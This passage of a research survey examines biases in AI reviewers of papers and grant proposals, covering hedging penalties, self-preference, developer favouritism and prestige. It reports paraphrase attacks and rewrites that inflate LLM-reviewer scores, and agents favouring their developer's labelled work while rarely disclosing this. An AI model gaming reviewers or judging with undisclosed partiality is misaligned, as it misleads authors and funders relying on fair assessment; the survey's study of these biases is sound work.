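| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Complexity of wording | +0.02 | +0.01 |

For novelty and breadth, the AI reviewers penalized the weaker version about twice as much as they rewarded the stronger one. The weaker version on breadth tied the paper's claims more closely to the settings the authors had tested, which a good reviewer would normally ask for.

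Half of the reviews used a strict prompt that instructed the model to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it affected the science. The strict prompt lowered the average rating by 1.36 points but did not remove the preference for bolder papers. The gap in novelty ratings between the two versions was 0.47 points under the ordinary prompt and 0.61 under the strict one.

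The rewriting models had more freedom here than in the 504-paper experiment. They could reorganise the text and edit captions and tables, and the automatic checks covered only features such as citations, equations and code. A rewrite that makes the key comparison easier to notice may improve the paper, so the result on favourable comparisons is less clearly a bias than the result on novelty.

One experiment seems to contradict the idea that AI reviewers penalize hedging. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM to use the AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers to rewrite the papers for a higher score. A single rewrite, which cost about $0.25, raised the rating by 0.45 points on average. The rewritten papers contained more emphasis words such as "robust", but also more hedges.

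The two findings can both be right. The rewriting instructions asked the LLM to answer the reviewer's criticisms and to scope claims appropriately, so it may have put hedges where the reviewer had complained of overclaiming, whereas Macharla Vasu and colleagues spread hedges throughout the paper. Baumann and colleagues' reviewer prompt also said that authors should be rewarded for being upfront about limitations, which might have reduced the penalty for hedging. And some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so the wording cannot account for all of the 0.45 points.

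Word choice can affect scores even when the tone does not obviously change. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Kaneko (2026) changed only the abstracts of papers. Ordinary paraphrases barely affected the scores. Paraphrases that a program had selected for high scores raised the scores considerably, although human annotators judged that these paraphrases preserved the meaning. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates such a gain, but luck cannot explain all of it, because the selected abstracts also scored better with AI reviewers that were not used in the selection.

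### Correlations in published papers

Two much larger studies looked at wording that authors had chosen themselves. The first, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026), examined the abstracts of about 99,000 articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. About one in six abstracts contained a phrase such as "the first attempt" or "an innovative approach". ChatGPT, which saw only titles and abstracts, rated these articles 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on a four-point scale, depending on the broad field.

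In health and life sciences, the phrases were associated with an extra 0.116 points for originality but only 0.002 for rigour. This suggests that ChatGPT did not simply rate the whole paper more favourably. The pattern could also arise without bias, because researchers who have done something new are more likely to say so. The study cannot separate that explanation from bias, but the rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues can, and it found that wording alone had an effect.

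In *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall also found that ChatGPT's scores rose with the complexity of the language more than expert scores did. In clinical medicine, for example, where Thelwall himself was the expert, sentence length had a correlation of 0.31 with ChatGPT's scores and 0.15 with his. This result has held up less well. When Li, Wang and colleagues made the wording of whole papers more or less complex, the average score hardly changed. The correlation may therefore reflect something else about papers with long sentences, or it may apply only to reviewers that read only the abstract.

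Kousha and Thelwall cite an analysis of eight journals in which abstracts generally stated findings more confidently than discussion sections did. An AI agent that chooses papers by their abstracts would therefore often see a claim without the doubts its authors express later in the paper.

### Human reviewers and tone

Human reviewers may also react to tone, but the evidence is thin. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared their AI reviewers with people only on the original papers, so we don't know whether people would also have marked down the cautious versions. They cite a 2024 simulated peer review by George Sayegh and colleagues that found a modest association between writing style and reviewers' recommendations. They also cite preliminary evidence from Stephen Politzer-Ahles and colleagues in 2020 that reviewers rate an abstract lower when it reads like non-native English. If that result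 holds, AI reviewers could be fairer than people to non-native writers while still penalising caution.

### Penalties for admitting limitations

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) reports that 27% of biomedical papers do not discuss their limitations, partly because authors fear that reviewers will reject a paper that admits serious weaknesses.

AI reviewers may give authors more reason to worry about disclosing limitations. According to *IntraGuard* (2026), chatbots often repeat the limitations that authors disclose and miss undisclosed ones. If each weakness the reviewer lists lowers the paper's score, an author who admits four problems will do worse than one who hides them. In a case described by *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), changes to the presentation alone raised a paper's rating from 3 to 6. The AI reviewer dropped or softened all six of its original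 criticisms, though the authors had added no experiments. Its two new criticisms concerned weaknesses that the authors had acknowledged in the revised text.

These observations suggest a penalty for disclosing limitations but do not measure it. Measuring it would require an experiment that gives reviewers the same paper with and without an honest account of its limitations. The experiment could instead show that disclosure helps, because many review forms include instructions to reward candour, and a reviewer that finds an undisclosed flaw may penalise the omission.

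There is more direct evidence about papers on AI's failings. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated several rounds of review and revision, and noticed that bias audits, jailbreak studies and analyses of model failures kept getting low scores. They then paired such papers with papers that proposed a new method and that human reviewers had rated the same. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers about failures 0.48 points lower on a ten-point scale, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.31 points lower.

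Some of this gap could be an artefact. If the comparison reused the papers whose low scores had first drawn attention, it would exaggerate the gap, because the team would have selected papers that scored low partly by chance. The human ratings are also noisy, so two papers with the same rating may differ in quality. But the gap ran in the same direction for three models from different developers, and the topics in question make up much of AI safety research. An AI reviewer that ranked safety papers alongside papers on new methods could therefore put the safety papers at a disadvantage, even before accounting for how carefully their results were worded.

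## When the author is an AI model or the reviewer's own developer

In Anthropic's August 2026 system for automated alignment research, Claude agents proposed experiments and other copies of Claude reviewed the proposals. Such a reviewer could favour a text because an AI wrote it, because its own model family wrote it, or because the text carries the name of the reviewer's developer. In one experiment, two AI reviewers scored AI-written research proposals almost a point higher than human-written ones on a five-point scale. How much reviewers favour their own model family varies from model to model. Nobody appears to have tested how the name of a model's developer affects the model's review of a research paper.

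### AI-written research proposals

*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI proposals for eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who works on the topic wrote a one-page plan. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek models from mid-2025 each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. All the plans followed one template, and GPT-4o corrected typos in the human ones so that mistakes would not reveal the author. Four of the paper's authors and two newer AI models scored the 32 anonymous plans from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

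| Who wrote the plan | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Average of the three AI models | 3.51 | 4.47 | 4.41 |
| Human researcher | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

The human reviewers scored human and AI plans about the same on average. Both AI reviewers preferred the AI plans in all eight projects. If each project were a coin toss, one reviewer would do this about 0.4% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Eight projects are too few to say how large the gap would be elsewhere. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about half a point.

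Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias, which assumes that the human scores were closer to the truth. The scoring guide gave top marks to plans that had coherent phases, listed their tools precisely and addressed their risks. The AI plans met these criteria almost by formula, with a uniform five-step structure, long lists of tools and a standard passage on risk. The gap in the AI reviewers' scores was more than a point on structure and tools, but only about 0.6 to 0.75 points on methods and feasibility. The AI reviewers may have followed the guide literally while the physicists gave less weight to polish.

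Before scoring each plan, the physicists had to guess whether a human or an AI had written it. They guessed right about three times in four, so some may have marked down plans they took for AI work. The AI reviewers' scores did not depend on guessing first, since a version of the ChatGPT reviewer that scored the plans before guessing showed the same one-point gap.

Even with the names removed, the two stronger AI reviewers correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written each of the 32 plans. They saw the plans together, which probably made the differences easier to spot.

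Evidence from real conferences is less clear. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using a statistical detector to estimate which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR, LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews did, by 0.25 points for ordinary papers and 0.63 points for LLM-assisted papers. Paper quality may explain much of this 0.38-point difference, because LLM-assisted papers were more common among the weakest submissions, and LLM-assisted reviews gave weak papers higher scores whether or not an LLM had helped to write them. When the team compared the two kinds of review of the same paper, the difference fell to 0.10 points and was no longer statistically significant.

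This weakens the case for favouritism without ruling it out. After the team divided the papers by quality, each group had 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers, and one analysis still found extra generosity of about half a point for middling papers. People also chose the final ratings, and most of the "LLM-assisted" papers, unlike the physics plans, were probably not written entirely by an AI.

### When the paper says that an AI did the work

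A reviewer that likes AI prose may still mark down a paper that discloses AI authorship. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls et al., 2026) changed only the statement of AI use in 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. Six AI reviewers rated the versions on a scale from 0 to 10. Saying that AI had helped with the writing, the code or the research made no significant difference to the ratings. Saying that AI had done everything lowered every reviewer's average rating, by between 0.2 and 4.1 points.

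According to an intermediate statement, an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, with the authors reviewing each step. An automated alignment researcher's report might include a similar statement. When the models gave a rating without writing a review, the statement lowered the rating by 0.48 points with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.19 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The penalty was not significant with three smaller or older models.

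Even 0.19 points can matter near an acceptance threshold. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer accepts the best 27.4% of papers. With Sonnet as the reviewer, disclosing the agent's role raised an accepted paper's chance of rejection by 18 percentage points beyond the effect of reviewing it a second time. The confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 33 points.

Leysen and colleagues argue that if experiments run by an AI deserve more doubt, a reviewer should examine the code and data. These reviewers instead lowered the rating without checking either. Together with the physics result, this suggests an unfortunate incentive to have an AI write a paper and not disclose it, because such a paper may do best with an AI reviewer.

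### Text from the reviewer's own model family

Self-preference means scoring text from one's own model family above equally good text from others. It is hard to measure because it requires establishing that the texts are equally good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) points out that a model compared with a much weaker one could correctly prefer its own answers every time.

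Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tried to remove writing style from the comparison. They had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, then score one another's choices on a seven-point scale. GPT-5.5 scored its own choices 0.86 points above the other models', and Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's choices highly. The team adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge. They also dropped two judges that barely distinguished between the choices, with at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion falling on two neighbouring scores. After these changes, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

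That average does not rule out self-preference in individual models. When the team included all ten judges again and allowed the degree of self-preference to vary among them, the average was still not significant, but the judges differed by about half a point.

The physics study found no sign that reviewers favoured their own vendor, since both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the highest scores. However, ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored ChatGPT's plans further above Claude's (0.50 points) than Claude Opus 4.8 did (0.38 points). This 0.12-point difference is in the direction of self-preference, but eight projects are too few to distinguish it from zero.

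Popov has stronger evidence from current models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 30 texts from the same briefs, on subjects from eigenvalues to a parking appeal. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon then scored all 90 for quality of writing from 0 to 10. To allow for real differences in quality, Popov calculated what each judge should have given its own family's text, based on how generous it was to the other families and how much the other judges liked that text:

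Self-preference = actual score − expected score

With no author named, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's writing 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 points lower. Gemini's score for its own family was higher than expected on all 30 briefs. Sonnet's result is less certain because the expected score depends on only two other judges. If both overrated Claude's writing, Sonnet would appear to underrate its own family even if it didn't.

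Older models also differed in the direction of their bias. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low.

A model can prefer its own family's text without seeing a name. In Popov's 90 texts, when the judge scored text from its own family, a filename naming that family instead of a rival added only 0.02 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.16 with Gemini. Both effects are much smaller than the preference for the text itself. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, likewise found self-preference when the judges were not told which model had written each answer. Telling them reduced the preference by about 8%.

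There are two common explanations for why a model might favour its own writing. It may recognise the writing, or it may favour text that it can easily predict, which usually includes its own. Chae and colleagues think their result counts against the second explanation, because a model's own choices of story ingredients should have been the most familiar to it. But choosing from a list is very different from writing a paper, so predictability could still matter for prose.

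### Labels whose effects cancel out

In an earlier experiment, Popov tested the effect of the label alone. He gave the same three judges four texts he had written without AI, each under six filenames. One filename was neutral, two contained a person's name, and three contained ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times, again for quality of writing, for a total of 10,944 scores.

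The largest average effect was an increase of 0.28 points, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 saw a rival's name instead of a neutral filename. The judges did not consistently favor their own families, as the bottom row of this table shows. Each number in that row is the judge's average score under its own family's name minus its average under its two rivals' names.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
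|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Part of a book | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Sample exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Sonnet's average change of −0.10 points describes only the first text well. Claude's name raised the exam answer's score by three-quarters of a point and lowered the scores of two other texts by about half a point. The average absolute change was 0.47 points. Random variation cannot explain this, because with so many repetitions the standard errors are only 0.01 to 0.03 points. The largest difference between any two filenames on one text was 0.85 points, also with Sonnet. That is 44% of the gap between the texts it rated best and worst.

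The effect of a label on one document has two parts:

Label effect = average effect across documents + effect specific to this document

An audit that reports only the average misses the second part, because its gains and losses cancel across papers. Each author has only one paper under review, so nothing offsets that paper's gain or loss.

The second part can be larger than the consistent part. Among the 90 AI-written texts, the consistent part accounted for about 63% of the variation due to labels with GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini, but only 18% with Sonnet. So the pattern in the first experiment was not specific to its four human-written texts.

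How the reviewer receives the document matters too. When Popov sent Sonnet the exam answer through the service he used for the main experiment, the answer scored 3.56 with a neutral filename and 4.25 with Claude's name. Through Anthropic's own software, the scores were 5.57 and 5.58. When he uploaded the text as a file, they were 4.77 and 4.49, so Claude's name lowered the score. This was an exploratory check with one model and one text, but it suggests that results from one set-up may be a poor guide to results from another.

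Popov's experiments measured only judgments of writing quality, and none of the four human-written texts was a research paper. A reviewer that has to assess evidence might respond more strongly to a name, or less.

Chae and colleagues tested authorship labels on 90 AI-written research proposals. They evened out the style and told the judges that each proposal was either their own or another model's. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects appeared regardless of which model had written the proposal. The experiment could not detect whether judges preferred their own proposals apart from the label, because the team had paired own and rival proposals that the judge already scored about equally. It does show that one label can raise one criterion and lower another, which an overall score would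 partly hide.

The same label can also have opposite effects on different topics. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how much they agreed with 4,800 short statements. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" reduced DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by about 6 percentage points overall and by 24 on international relations, but raised it by about 1 point on the war in Gaza. Three of the four models agreed less with a statement when told they had written it, the reverse of what Chae and colleagues found for quality scores. Agreeing with a claim is a different task from judging research, so the sizes of these effects may not be the same in automated review.

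### Work that carries the developer's name

The closest tests of favouritism towards a developer concern chatbot answers, career advice and news. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents a file of answers and asked them to pick the best one for each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 more often than those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets, though it may simply have treated GPT-4o as the better model. The agents rarely disclosed that the labels had influenced them.

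Another of their experiments had models describe research papers rather than review them. A user with an interesting job at one AI company had a better-paid but duller offer from another, and asked for studies on how much interesting work matters. All the Claude models described the literature as more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. Claude Fable 5 mentioned one paper, on how employees can reshape a dull job, in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic and 15% when the user worked there. Its summaries of the paper also favoured moving more strongly when the offer came from Anthropic. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

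An AI agent that selects papers for a safety assessment could be biased in which papers it selects or how it summarizes them, even if it never scores them. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude models, so their results are not a fair ranking of developers.

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, then measured whether the models were kinder about their own developer. On a scale from 0 (no partiality) to 1 (complete partiality), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of partiality in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. At each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial, although it may also have been better at noticing that it was being tested.

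Finke and Casper also used models to grade the answers and found no partiality in their grading. But the graders could not see which company's model had written each answer, so this is weak evidence about a reviewer that can see a laboratory's name.

A model's preference among AI companies may depend on the identity it is given. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), one line in the instructions told each model either its true identity or a rival's. The models preferred the company that matched their assigned identity, even when both the model and the company were fictional. The study measured general attitudes to companies, not judgements of their work, but it suggests that an AI reviewer's bias could depend on its instructions as well as its training.

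The nearest evidence from actual papers comes from Leysen and colleagues, who also named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the agent that had run the experiments. When it gave only a rating, Claude Haiku 5.5 deducted 0.07 points for Claude, 0.16 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for Gemini. Gemini 3.8 Flash deducted 0.12 for Gemini, 0.19 for Claude and 0.27 for ChatGPT. Both deducted least for their own developer's product, but Gemini 3.1 Pro deducted least for Claude. The team did not test whether these differences between names could be due to chance. The names also identified a tool used in the research, whereas a paper from Anthropic or Google DeepMind names the developer as the author.

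## Grading proposals, where an author's record may count as evidence

A grant proposal has no results to check, so a funder has to predict whether the applicants can do what they describe, and their past work may help. In 2021 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked reviewers to consider the "investigators" and the "environment" as well as the planned research (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021, *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*).

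A reviewer that lets an applicant's record change its verdict shows prestige bias by definition, but for a proposal, the biased verdict may be more accurate. How much the record should count depends largely on how well the reviewer can judge the proposal itself, and AI reviewers have judged proposals poorly in published tests.

### The case for using the record

The strongest case comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how to combine an earlier expectation, called a prior, with new evidence. Suppose every project has a true quality from 0 to 100, which becomes clear only years later. A funder's past projects by applicants with strong records averaged 65, and those by newcomers averaged 55. Within each group, the standard deviation was 10 points. A reviewer now reads one proposal from each group and scores both at 70, with errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. The best estimate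 of a project's quality is then:

Estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × prior

w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so w is 100 / (100 + 100), or 0.5. The estimate is 67.5 for the established applicant and 62.5 for the newcomer. A funder that treated the two proposals as equal would end up with worse projects over many such pairs.

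An author's record deserves more weight when the proposal's text is a less reliable guide. AI may be making the text less reliable, because anyone can now use it to produce a polished plan, and the AI reviewers in the physics experiment preferred such plans to those by working researchers. Funders also have less time for each application. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, now assesses nearly twice as many competitive applications as in 2017.

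### Why the record may deserve less weight

The proposal may already reflect the applicant's record, because experienced applicants know what reviewers like to read. A reviewer that doesn't correct for this counts the applicant's experience twice. If experience adds 5 points to the established applicant's reading without improving the project, the corrected reading is 65, the estimate falls to 65, and the lead over the newcomer shrinks from 5 points to 2.5.

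A review process with two stages can count an applicant's record twice. UKRI's panel members see the outside reviewers' scores and comments before they give their own first scores, as Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*. If the reviewers raised a score because of the applicant's record, a panel member who raises it again for the same reason gives the record too much weight.

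A policy change at the Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation, which funds young chemists and life scientists, suggests that part of an institution's advantage comes through in the text of its applicants' proposals. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, found that applicants from the ten most prestigious institutions used to reach the second round at 1.6 times the average rate. After the foundation told applicants to leave their names and institutions out of the first proposal, the figure fell to 1.2. The remaining advantage could come from better ideas or better writing. Because the study compares different years, changes in the applicants or reviewers could explain some of the fall. The comparison also doesn't include what applicants went on to discover, so it can't show whether seeing names and institutions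 had made reviewers' choices better or worse.

A second objection is that past success partly reflects past advantage. Someone with an early grant or a well-equipped laboratory has had more chances to produce good work. This does not refute the Bayesian argument, because the record may still predict success if those advantages last. But it suggests that the funder should try to predict how much the grant would add, since a rich laboratory might carry out the project anyway.

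Reviewers may also score equally strong records differently. In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed applications for Swedish medical fellowships and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to receive comparable scores. An AI reviewer trained on such scores could learn the same double standard.

Newcomers also can't build a record without funding. Applicants interviewed for *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* believed that panels screened people by their credentials and funding history more than by their ideas. If they are right, the funder never learns what the rejected newcomers would have done, so its low expectations of newcomers go untested.

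The same formula can also favour a newcomer. Funders know less about newcomers, so the prior for them should be less certain. If the standard deviation of newcomers' projects is 20 points instead of 10, w rises to 0.8 and the newcomer's estimate rises from 62.5 to 67, almost level with the established applicant's 67.5. Assuming normal distributions, the chance that the project's true quality exceeds 80 is then about 7% for the newcomer and 4% for the established applicant. A funder that hopes for a few outstanding successes should therefore prefer the newcomer.

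### Competence and institutional names

Suppose an applicant wants to test whether AI models hide their abilities. Working code from a similar experiment is direct evidence that the applicant can run the test. A famous university's name is evidence only because of what is usually true of people who work there, and it adds little once a reviewer has examined the code. The name may be more useful if the project needs something that only a few institutions have, such as access to an unreleased model, but the reviewer could also ask about that access directly.

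In its guidance, UKRI similarly asks whether the team has relevant experience "appropriate to career stage", but tells reviewers not to use "journal metrics, conference rankings or personal metrics" as a substitute for assessing an applicant's contributions. AI reviewers may not make that distinction, since the models that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested tended to favour authors with many top publications. A publication count doesn't show whether any of the publications concerned the paper's subject.

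Hiding identities can remove real evidence as well as prestige. Nakamura and colleagues had new reviewers score 1,200 old NIH applications, with and without the applicants' identities. The team had matched some applications by Black and white scientists on earlier scores and other features. Among these, hiding identities roughly halved the gap in scores by lowering white scientists' scores, while Black scientists' scores stayed the same. The planned test of this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). If the effect is real, white applicants may have lost an unearned advantage, or their applications may have relied more on describing their earlier work, which made less sense with the names removed.

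Howell and colleagues argue that the effect of affiliation in their audit of GPT-4o-mini was bias. They accept that an affiliation can carry information about resources and past work, but their versions of each paper were identical, so prestige carried "no incremental information" about the work. They also consider the objection that an editor who expects better papers from a famous laboratory might rationally reject a weaker-looking one from elsewhere. They reply that such an editor has a queue of papers and limited space, whereas GPT-4o-mini judged each paper alone.

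This reply doesn't fully answer the Bayesian argument, which doesn't depend on a queue. GPT-4o-mini had no information showing that the versions were identical, and a reviewer whose reading is uncertain could reasonably adjust its estimate of even a single paper. Howell and colleagues have a stronger case if a review should judge only what is on the page. That rule makes sense for a finished paper, whose methods and results a reviewer can check, but two applicants could submit the same proposal and have very different chances of carrying it out. An audit experiment can measure how much a name changes a proposal's score. To show that the change is a mistake, a funder would also need to know how such projects turn out.

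### How well AI systems grade proposals

Thelwall and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They gave six models 2,267 engineering, physical science and social science applications that UKRI had received in 2023. To protect the applicants' ideas, UKRI required the team to work in a secure environment cut off from the internet, so they could use only small and medium-sized models that anyone can download.

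The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times with slightly different prompts. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with those of UKRI's reviewers. (A rank correlation is 1 if two judges put the proposals in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.) When choosing the better of two proposals, Gemma would agree with the reviewers between 57% and 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

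Human reviewers barely agreed with one another either. The average correlation was 0.24 between two reviewers, compared with 0.19 between Gemma and one reviewer. The gap was much wider for panel members, whose scores had a correlation of 0.38 with each other's but only 0.14 with Gemma's. Part of that gap exists because the panel members had all seen the same reviewers' scores.

Gemma also had less information, because UKRI supplied only the sections on the project's vision and approach. The prompt still included a question about the team's ability to deliver. The test cannot show whether adding the team's record would help, because it only measures how well a model grades a proposal without it.

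An earlier test, Sandström and Thelwall's *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), found similar results using 142 applications from 1994 for the Swedish fellowships that Wennerås and Wold had studied. The models' overall scores had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores. The highest was 0.33, for Gemma when it read only titles and summaries. When two expert panels judged the same application, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, but this figure is based on only 26 applications, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

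Sandström and Thelwall removed the applicants' personal details but still asked the models to score each applicant's competence. These scores also tended to agree weakly with the experts'. Competent people may write recognisably better proposals, or experts who liked a project may also have rated its author highly, so that a model could predict both scores from the project alone. The models did about as well with a summary as with the full text, and Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were making "pattern-based guesses" instead of evaluating the plans.

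Thorne and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer would notice faults added to proposals. They altered six computer science proposals from one British university in 42 ways, such as inflating a budget, compressing a timetable or removing key staff. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B reviewed the altered proposals in three ways: in a single pass, section by section, and as a "council" of five personas with a chair. Three other models judged whether each review identified the fault.

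The reviews caught 21.2% of the faults. Reading section by section worked best, while the council cost more than a single reading and did no better. Faults in the team's competence were especially hard to spot, with only 75 of 889 reviews (about 8%) clearly identifying them. One altered proposal omitted the sentence about a researcher's relevant technical skills but kept the list of prestigious conferences where the researcher had published. A reviewer that accepts such a passage may be treating prestige as a substitute for competence. But a missing sentence leaves no visible error, and the study did not test whether people would notice the omission.

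Models did somewhat better on research ideas from students. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 one-page proposals on language processing and machine learning, an original and a revision from each of 35 teams. Of four AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest correlation with the average human score, at 0.46. Individual human reviewers reached 0.58, but the average included each reviewer's own score, which inflates their correlation.

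An AI judge's scores can be close to human scores without putting proposals in the right order, which is what a funder with a fixed budget needs. Qwen 2.5 72B missed the average human score by 0.58 points on a five-point scale, about as much as an individual reviewer did. But its ranking of proposals on the same question had a correlation of only 0.07 with the human ranking.

Human reviewers ranked undergraduates' proposals above those of graduate students on the same questions. Seniority did not predict better ideas in this small test, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

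These results roughly indicate how much weight to give a reading. If each UKRI reviewer's score is the proposal's quality plus an independent error, then the correlation between two reviewers, 0.24, is also the right weight w for one reviewer's reading. The same assumption gives a weight of about 0.49 for the average of three reviewers and 0.14 for Gemma's ten readings. The table applies these weights to the original example, in which both proposals scored 70 and the priors were 65 and 55.

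| Who read the proposal | Weight on the reading | Established applicant | Newcomer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three human reviewers | 0.49 | 67.5 | 62.4 | 5.1 |
| One human reviewer | 0.24 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 65.7 | 57.1 | 8.6 |

With Gemma as the only reader, a funder that followed the formula would decide almost entirely on the author's record, so any unfairness in that record would affect the decision almost in full. That is a good reason to find better readers. A stronger model's assessment might deserve much more weight, but UKRI's secure environment kept the leading commercial models out of this test.

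The calculation also treats whatever the reviewers agree on as quality. UKRI's reviewers could see the section on the team, so some of their agreement may have come from the applicants' reputations. Reviewers can also agree and still predict poorly. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article in favour of a partial lottery, found that among NIH grants with scores in the best fifth, the scores predicted later productivity little better than chance. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants did find a relationship between scores and later productivity, so reviewers may be able to tell good applications from weak ones but not the best from the very good.

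### Grantmaking in AI safety

AI safety funders openly take applicants' records into account. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund writes that it favours people with "a track record of previous valuable work", especially in a related area, but is also "very open" to people new to AI safety if they show other signs of promise. The fund also considers what additional money would achieve, since someone who does good work with $100,000 might not make good use of millions. This partly addresses the problem of funding rich laboratories for work they would do anyway.

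FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has relied even more on reputation. It explains in *Grantmaking* that it can consider only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it has limited capacity to evaluate applications. This saves a lot of reading but excludes capable researchers whom no suitable expert knows.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has invited anyone to apply to its AI governance programme, including people who work independently. According to the listings site Granted AI, its call for technical safety research began with a 300-word expression of interest. A newcomer can complete this more easily than a full proposal, but reviewers have little besides the applicant's record to judge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that the AI Safety Fund chose one group of grantees from over 100 proposals through "a rigorous review process", a phrase that doesn't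 specify how much the applicants' records counted.

One critic, who ran an AI policy group that depended on donors in this field, argues that the major funders judge most governance applications informally, without written scoring criteria. Personal connections could then influence decisions without anyone noticing. The critic sent a draft to the five largest institutional donors and reports that several people corrected details, but none changed the main point. This is one disappointed grantee's account, and it concerns governance more than technical research. With written criteria, a funder would at least have to decide how many points an author's record is worth.

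No AI safety funder appears to have published an evaluation of AI grading, and it is unclear whether any of them uses AI to screen applications. The best-known example comes from biomedicine, where Spain's La Caixa Foundation used a specially trained model to flag about one in six applications to one of its calls as likely failures. Two people then checked each flagged application, Science|Business reported. Sandström and Thelwall explain that the foundation rejects a flagged application at this stage only if both people also consider it weak, and that this has slightly reduced the number of full reviews. The human check protects applicants from the model's mistakes, but less so if the people share its bias toward established names.

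An AI safety funder would also find it harder to set the prior. The example's figures of 65 and 55 depend on the funder knowing how earlier projects turned out. A malaria charity can count cases, but nobody can observe how much a paper on deceptive AI reduced the chance of a catastrophe. A "strong record" in AI safety may mean that respected people liked the applicant's earlier work. A reviewer that uses such a record to predict success is relying partly on prestige, which it was supposed to ignore.

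## How to test a reviewer of AI safety research and judge whether its bias matters

No published audit appears to have tested AI reviewers on alignment papers labelled with the names of AI laboratories. The nearest evidence is a small part of the ICLR 2025 audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, which covered 21 subfields. In the subfield for alignment, fairness, safety and privacy, the stronger institutions won 6.9 percentage points more comparisons than the weaker ones, averaged over the nine models. The average for all subfields was about 7.2 points.

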